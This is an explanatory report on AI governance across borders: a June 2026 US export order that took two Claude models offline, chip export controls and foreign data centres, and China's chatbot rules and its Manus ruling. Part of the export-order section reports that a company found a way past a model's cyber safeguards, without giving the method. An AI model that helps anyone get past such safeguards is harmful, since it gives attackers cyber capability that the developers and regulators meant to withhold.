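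State law has made it harder for developers to avoid publishing a safety framework. A large developer can stay out of the Paris Call, and in 2023 it could ignore Anthropic's policy, but it must now publish a framework if it trains a model above the computing threshold and offers it in California. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about five times that amount of computing, so the law now requires xAI to publish a type of document that a competitor introduced.

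## The American order of June 2026 that switched off two Claude models

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois work mainly through published documents and fines. The federal government used a much stronger power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off within hours, for Americans as well as foreigners, and Fable stayed off for almost three weeks.

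### Who had Mythos before the order

Anthropic restricted this technology first. In early April it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that it could help attackers as much as defenders. Project Glasswing, as the scheme was called, let companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia search their own code first. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

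Later in April Anthropic proposed giving some 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had security concerns and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many partners without hindering the government's own use. The security concerns were reasonable, since that same week Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission.

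On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Like the later versions, they were one model under two names. Fable had safeguards that Anthropic said would interrupt fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, while Mythos went only to vetted partners. The table shows who could use each model over the next three weeks. The number of American organisations comes from Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

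| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | Anyone | The approved American organisations, with talks about adding others |

### How an export control works

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a list of the types of product that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. But it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public consultation.

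Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge abroad. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer who is there on a temporary visa, the law counts this as an export to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

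Using a model online probably does not count as an export. A user in Lyon sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce advised that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

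Legal scholars have suggested two arguments that Commerce could make. One is that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though experts can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

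The other argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreigner only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

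The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously explain a ban on Canadians. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce to ask for its legal basis, its evidence and its criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four was Jay Obernolte, whose draft bill would override state laws on AI development. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

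### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address can indicate which country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people also reach a model through somebody else's software. If a hospital in Ohio uses a records system that passes doctors' questions to Fable, Anthropic sees only requests from the software company's account and cannot tell that one came from a Canadian doctor on a work visa. To obey the order and keep the hospital as a user, Anthropic would have needed the software company to check the hospital and the hospital to check its staff, all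 on a Friday evening.

Under the order, Anthropic could either shut the models off for everyone or risk breaking the law whenever a foreigner used them. As The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* observes, a rule about nationality led to a worldwide outage.

Because of indivisibility, a ban that the American government had meant for foreigners also affected Americans. Bradford's theory describes the opposite result, in which indivisibility extends the protection of a strict law to foreigners.

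*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Americans who lose a product are presumably more likely than foreigners to complain to Congress. But how the government loosened the order suggests that the practical difficulty was real. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could then check customers against the list instead of having to check each person's nationality.

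With more time, a developer could probably obey a nationality rule. Banks already check customers' identities, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use frontier models to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals. Such checks would be expensive and deter some customers, but they would let a government cut off foreigners without cutting off its own voters. The next order of this kind might therefore last longer.

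### What each side said about the cause

Both sides agree that another company reported a way past the safeguards. Anthropic has identified that company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Accounts differ on which model was involved. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the company had got past the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the model was Fable. The Next Web links the order to a different event, a public post on 10 June in which someone claimed to have defeated Fable's safeguards.

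The difference matters because anyone could use Fable, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Fable is the more likely answer, since Sacks and Anthropic agreed on it despite disagreeing about much else. The official may have been using "Mythos" loosely to mean the model underneath both products.

The government argued that Anthropic had refused to act. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only after it refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'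 triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the finding was narrow. It said it had seen the method expose only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked Fable's hacking skills in general. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to trick, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models.

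Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also disputed that officials had given it a fair chance to cooperate. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that Anthropic claimed it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

Later evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the finding was. After reviewing it for two weeks with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it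 also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. This is mostly Anthropic's account, but Commerce lifted the controls after the fix, so it presumably no longer saw a danger that justified a ban.

Commerce has given much less detail about its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

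Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without limits. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kahn (2026) quotes both views in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The grudge theory is somewhat weaker because OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, also had to hold a model back later that month.

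### The voluntary testing order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that was meant to handle such cases by agreement. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme with the developers. It would work in three steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
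2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this scheme authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. That sentence does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Commerce demanded a licence ten days later under export law, so it did not break the order, though it went against the order's spirit.

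After June a developer could hardly treat the scheme as optional. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request and after giving it the partners' names. OpenAI called this a short-term step and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said the reviews it had gone through were not sustainable. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and a share of its computing power for testing.

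Federal control has since expanded, mostly out of public view. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It also reports that the administration asked the leading developers to pause research that could help break encryption. The NSA disputes reports of such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet and that these posed no immediate threat. They did not announce a pause.

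### What happened to allies

The order made no exception for friendly countries. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the ban also covered its foreign staff.

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 16 June, several delegations talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. The list Lutnick issued ten days later included only American organisations, and he kept the right to change it "at any time".

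Allies got Fable back on 1 July because Anthropic had satisfied the US government, and they had little part in the settlement. That day a spokesman for the European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which suggests the EU still did not have access to it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* also quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wanted partners to be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

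On this rule, the United States was the core and its allies were the periphery, because no ally could change the decision. Anthropic was in a better position than any allied government because it could negotiate, offer a new filter and promise early access to future models. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days.

The allies' loss was limited, however. Foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models or download Chinese models, whose makers did not need Lutnick's permission. The EU also had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work. Rostoum expects governments to remember the episode anyway, because it showed that Washington could cut off, without warning, a service they relied on. An official at the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American companies where possible and build around them otherwise.

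### Volatility and the security case

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the policy reversals harmed security as well as investment. Restricting a model just before its release does not slow the development of stronger ones, and shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less shared evidence about dangers that could affect them all.

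There is still a good case for holding such models back for a time. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June a joint statement by Western intelligence agencies warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks was "not years, it is months". Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If the people who maintain power grids and web browsers get such a model first, they can use those months to repair their software. The repairs remain useful even if, as Graylin and Rosenwasser argue, export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

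But this supports Project Glasswing more than the order of 12 June, which also took Mythos away from the defenders. American defenders lost two weeks of a lead that Anthropic thought might last only six months, and foreign defenders lost more. Meanwhile, attackers could use other models, which found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them.

The charge of volatility is only partly fair. A few days into the ban, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). That is roughly what happened, so lifting the ban was less of a U-turn than Chatham House suggests. The lack of published criteria is a more serious fault, because developers could not know in advance how strong a model had to be, or how weak its safeguards, before Commerce would act. In July Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier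 releases and pointed to the voluntary scheme as the framework for the time being.

By September OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the most powerful of those skills to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting particular skills on a shared service is much easier than sorting users by nationality, and it keeps a dangerous skill from a few people without cutting off every ordinary user.

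## American chips in foreign data centres

A developer can change what a model will do for a customer thousands of miles away, but the chips that run the model have to be in a building somewhere. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, sells its best ones in racks that weigh over a tonne and need constant power and cooling. Nobody can download a copy of a chip, so chips should be the easiest part of AI for a government to control.

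### How American law follows a chip

Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. A chip may go from there to a server maker in Malaysia and on to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without ever entering the United States. American law can cover it anyway, through what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contains a version with three tests:

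1. The product is an advanced chip, or a computer or component on the same American control list.
2. It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose major equipment is.
3. It is going to a place or a buyer that the rule covers.

Almost every advanced chip meets the second test, because designers use American software and factories use American machines. A seller in Taiwan therefore needs the same licence as a seller in California. The rule relies on control of supply, because a factory that ignored it could lose its American machines, software and customers.

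Successive American governments have mostly changed the third test. In 2022 the controls on AI chips mainly targeted China. In 2023 the Commerce Department extended them to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended them to the whole world.

### The Diffusion Framework

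The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups in an attempt to decide where the world's AI computing would be. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the worry behind it, which was that cloud companies build where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and some of those places are hard to insulate from Beijing.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
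| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, France and Germany | Companies based there could mostly buy without a licence |
| Middle | Most of the world, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia | Licences up to a national cap, then refusal |
| Barred | China and other places under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

The list split the European Union. Ten members were in the favoured group and the other seventeen, including Poland, were in the middle one.

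Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million points of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800. The cap equalled about 50,000 H100s, the figure in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

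Large cloud companies could apply for a separate authorisation that spared them from needing a licence for each shipment. An American company with this status had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the favoured countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with chips equal to a million H100s could therefore put the equivalent of 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, more than the basic cap allowed the Emirates' own buyers to import under ordinary licences. The Framework favoured foreign sites run by American companies over those run by anyone else.

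Those sites would have had to meet detailed American standards. BIS required an outside assessor to certify each year that the site met the security controls used for sensitive federal systems. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to vet staff for ties to Chinese government bodies, end any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and report twice a year on every advanced chip they held. They also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries, though they could run finished models for customers there.

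None of this took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the Framework and told officials not to enforce it. The main reasons given in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) were that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), the administration was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

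The middle group got the core to adjust, with help from American companies that wanted to sell to it. It is hard to say whether the group's complaints or the companies' mattered more.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, the day the Framework's duties would have begun, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The United States had bargained with one government instead of using the formula the Framework had offered to foreign governments.

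G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the campus with its data-centre business, Khazna. Under the plan, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would run the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region.

Emirati law governs the land and the buildings, but American security rules apply as a condition of buying the chips. When Commerce approved sales to G42 in November 2025, it made them conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised to bring their own technology-security rules closer to American ones. If G42 broke its conditions, Commerce could refuse the next shipment. That threat is strong while the campus is growing and needs more chips every year, but it would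 weaken once the campus was full.

American companies also expected to get most of the computing power. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42 alone would have received 100,000 chips a year, twice the Framework's basic cap for the whole country over three years. In return the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own.

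Commerce approved much less. The November 2025 authorisation let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, though actual shipments could be lower. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the announced campus, in 2026. Microsoft reported in late 2025 that elsewhere in the Emirates it already had chips with the computing power of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400.

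The campus fits the wider sense of an exclave fairly well, since American companies run it under American conditions on foreign land. But the Emirates had money and electricity to bargain with, and got better terms than the Framework offered. The deal covered only chips, so when Commerce barred foreigners from two Claude models in June 2026, Emiratis lost access too.

### Data embassies

Some governments have tried a purer kind of exclave, in which the host state gives up some of its powers over a data centre. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps backups of essential state databases, such as its land and population registers, in a government data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia wanted to be able to keep governing if an invasion or a cyberattack destroyed its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission, and its courts cannot have the equipment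 searched or seized. Estonia got this immunity from a state that could grant it, unlike HavenCo, which had sought similar immunity on a platform that no government recognised.

Saudi Arabia proposed something broader in April 2025, when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A foreign government runs a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use, under its own law, with privileges like those of an embassy.
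- A company runs the data centre under an agreement between the two governments, and the foreign state's law again applies.
- A Saudi-based provider hosts foreign customers' data under the law of a country that the Saudi authorities have approved, and Saudi courts may help to enforce that country's court orders.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law appears to be still a draft.

The law could settle only part of the question, even if Saudi Arabia passes it. If an Indian ministry opened a hub in Riyadh with Nvidia chips, Indian law would govern the data, but Saudi Arabia could not waive the conditions that the US Commerce Department had put on the chips. Estonia's arrangement is less exposed to such conditions because a backup of a land register doesn't need advanced AI chips.

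### What governs chip exports in December 2026

Long after Washington rejected the Framework, its text was still in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted. By June 2026, Commerce had still not issued a replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026). Meanwhile, it tightened some controls and loosened others.

The American government loosened its chip export rules for China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that from January 2026 the Commerce Department would consider some applications individually instead of presuming refusal. The policy covers Nvidia's H200, which is better than the H100 but a generation behind the Blackwell chips. Under the Federal Register text (2026), the seller must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order.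 The American government takes 25 per cent of the revenue. This payment makes the policy harder to defend as a security measure, because it does not make an H200 any less useful to a Chinese laboratory.

The United States tightened its chip export rules for other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restored the older licence requirements for countries that had them before the Framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to fill a data centre in Johor but an American company building next door does not. The rules still favour American-run sites, although the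 national caps have gone.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three bills to tighten export controls, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and its sponsors originally proposed requiring location verification on exported chips. The Match Act presses allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

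### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may be able to rent them abroad. It can send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without any chip entering China. The US Commerce Department's old advice that remote use of software is not an export made this difficult to stop.

The November rule avoids this difficulty by regulating the data centre's chips instead of the rental. A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) announced the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, an unusual admission from the agency in charge of export controls. The rule is only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of data centres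 dropping Chinese customers.

Commerce itself caused an earlier gap. Since November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had also needed a licence for advanced chips. After Commerce said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, some sellers were unsure whether this requirement still applied. Commerce did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

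Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a single unnamed source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. Nvidia said the confirmation changed nothing for it because Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter. But that letter would presumably not have bound other companies that build and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips. If the source's estimate is even roughly right, a badly worded announcement let through more computing power than Commerce licensed to G42.

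Smuggling is harder to measure because those involved hide it. American prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert chips to China, which the company denies. The Business Times reports that lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about diverted chips, and that the hearing helped the three bills.

### How far behind Huawei is

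Chinese buyers could also turn to a Chinese supplier. Huawei makes the Ascend chips that China's government hopes will replace Nvidia's, and one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, uses them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion.

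In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would give Colossus 2 the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. This compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many. Still, a single very large site is useful for training a frontier model, and Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

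Huawei's bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's computing output would be about 99 times Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would have eleven times as much memory, but its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, up from about 1 per cent.

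Legal sales could matter more. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CFR, an American think tank, wants the export controls kept. China's shortage is partly a result of those controls, and the American government has changed its mind about them several times since 2022.

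American control over hardware has therefore held fairly well, with some leaks, but it has done much less to limit what people do with the hardware. China's best open model is about three months behind the best closed one, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. Chinese developers have made do with rented and smuggled chips, older stock and more efficient training, and American officials accuse some of them of training on American models' answers.

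### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States cannot police the whole chip supply chain alone, and in December 2025 the State Department launched a partnership called Pax Silica. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

The declaration asks members to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It also asks them to invest together, reduce their dependence on suppliers that could use it to coerce them, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China. It is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it does not legally bind members.

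Members chose to sign the declaration, but Washington writes the export rules alone and can change them without asking its partners. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, and eleven months later Commerce added it and four other countries to the licence list.

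## China's AI rules at home, in Hong Kong and over Manus

In April 2026, China ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company based in Singapore, seven months before the United States added Singapore to its chip licence list. China is the obvious candidate for a second core because it builds frontier models and has regulated chatbots since 2023, but most of its AI rules apply only on the mainland. The Manus order relied on investment law rather than AI rules.

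### What a chatbot must pass

China's main rule on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies. It puts extra duties on any service for the mainland public that could shape public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company must:

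1. File details of its algorithm with the CAC.
2. Test its training data and the model's answers, and write a security assessment.
3. Submit the results to the CAC's provincial office and then to the national one, which registers the service.

By the CAC's count, 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

A technical standard from 2024 set the pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting people to subvert state power to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Most of these concern what a model writes, whereas California's law concerns catastrophes.

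Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content with both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden tag in the file. Platforms must check for the tag and warn users about content that appears to be AI-made.

In 2026 regulators turned to chatbots that imitate human company and to AI agents. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules for such chatbots would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user talked about suicide. Agents are harder to fit into the existing system because testing single answers reveals little about software that acts over many steps.

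China still has no general AI law. The government listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it with vaguer wording in the 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The agency cannot pass laws, and a month later the legislature had not passed one.

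### Why these rules mostly stay at home

The 2023 measures exempt services that are not offered to the mainland public. DeepSeek, for example, would not have to register a chatbot it launched only for Brazilians. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, but the leading American chatbots are not sold in the mainland.

China meets most of Bradford's conditions for spreading rules through a market, since it has a huge number of consumers, capable regulators and a taste for strict rules. But compliance is easy to divide. A company that applied Chinese political censorship worldwide would lose customers elsewhere, so it has every reason to make a separate version. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, and Apple's customers in other countries did not have to use it. (Some Chinese models that people download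 abroad still refuse political questions, though users can train this out.)

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is under Chinese sovereignty but has its own legal system. Under Article 18 of the Basic Law, the city's constitution, a national law applies there only if Beijing adds it to an annex, and the law must concern defence, foreign affairs or another matter outside the city's autonomy. This resembles the 1865 test of whether an Act of Parliament extended to a British colony. Beijing used the power in 2020 to impose a national security law on the city but has not used it for AI. The mainland's rules on registration, labelling and human-like chatbots therefore do not apply to services offered only in Hong Kong.

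American companies restrict access to AI in Hong Kong more than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the city off their lists of supported places, although Hong Kong law bans neither company's models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers there from connecting to its models, but businesses could still use them through Microsoft's cloud. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the same chip controls apply there as on the mainland.

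Hong Kong has adopted mainland AI technology partly because two companies in San Francisco will not serve the city. In 2025 its civil servants began to use a local substitute, HKPilot, a drafting tool from a publicly funded centre led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The centre built its first model by further training one from DeepSeek. Hong Kong has not adopted the mainland's AI rules. It has no AI statute and relies on existing laws, such as its privacy ordinance, and a voluntary guideline on generative AI from April 2025.

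### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent that can, for instance, open a file of job applications, score them and rank the candidates. Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect, a company founded in April 2022, whose engineers reportedly built the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and launched Manus in March 2025. That spring they raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor, and in mid-2025 they moved the headquarters and most of the China-based staff to Singapore.

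Such moves were common enough to be nicknamed "Singapore-washing". In *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'* (Forster and Kua, 2026), Wendy Chang of the research institute MERICS said that companies moved to get foreign funding, face looser regulation or look less Chinese, and that Beijing had tolerated this until then.

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a price the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The events that followed the announcement took eight months.

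| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 January | China's commerce ministry said it would assess the deal under its rules on exports, technology, data, outbound investment and mergers |
| March | Newspapers reported that two Manus executives could not leave China, or had been advised not to |
| 27 April | The NDRC's security review office prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it |
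| By 11 June | Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems |
| 11 August | Manus told users that it was leaving Meta |
| 1 September | Manus became independent again under its three founders |

### The legal basis

Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the decision was a single line. Because the decision gave no reasons and the law allows no appeal, the legal argument has to be reconstructed. Chambers does so roughly as follows.

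China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Under security review rules in force since 2021, foreign investors must notify the authorities before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can steer the company's decisions or technology. The review office can prohibit a deal if it finds a danger to national security. If the prohibited deal has already gone through, the parties must return to their earlier position.

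The office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", although Meta was buying a Singapore company. Chambers thinks the word "project" let the office treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous process. On that reading, the American purchase triggered the review, and the office had authority because of the earlier work in China.

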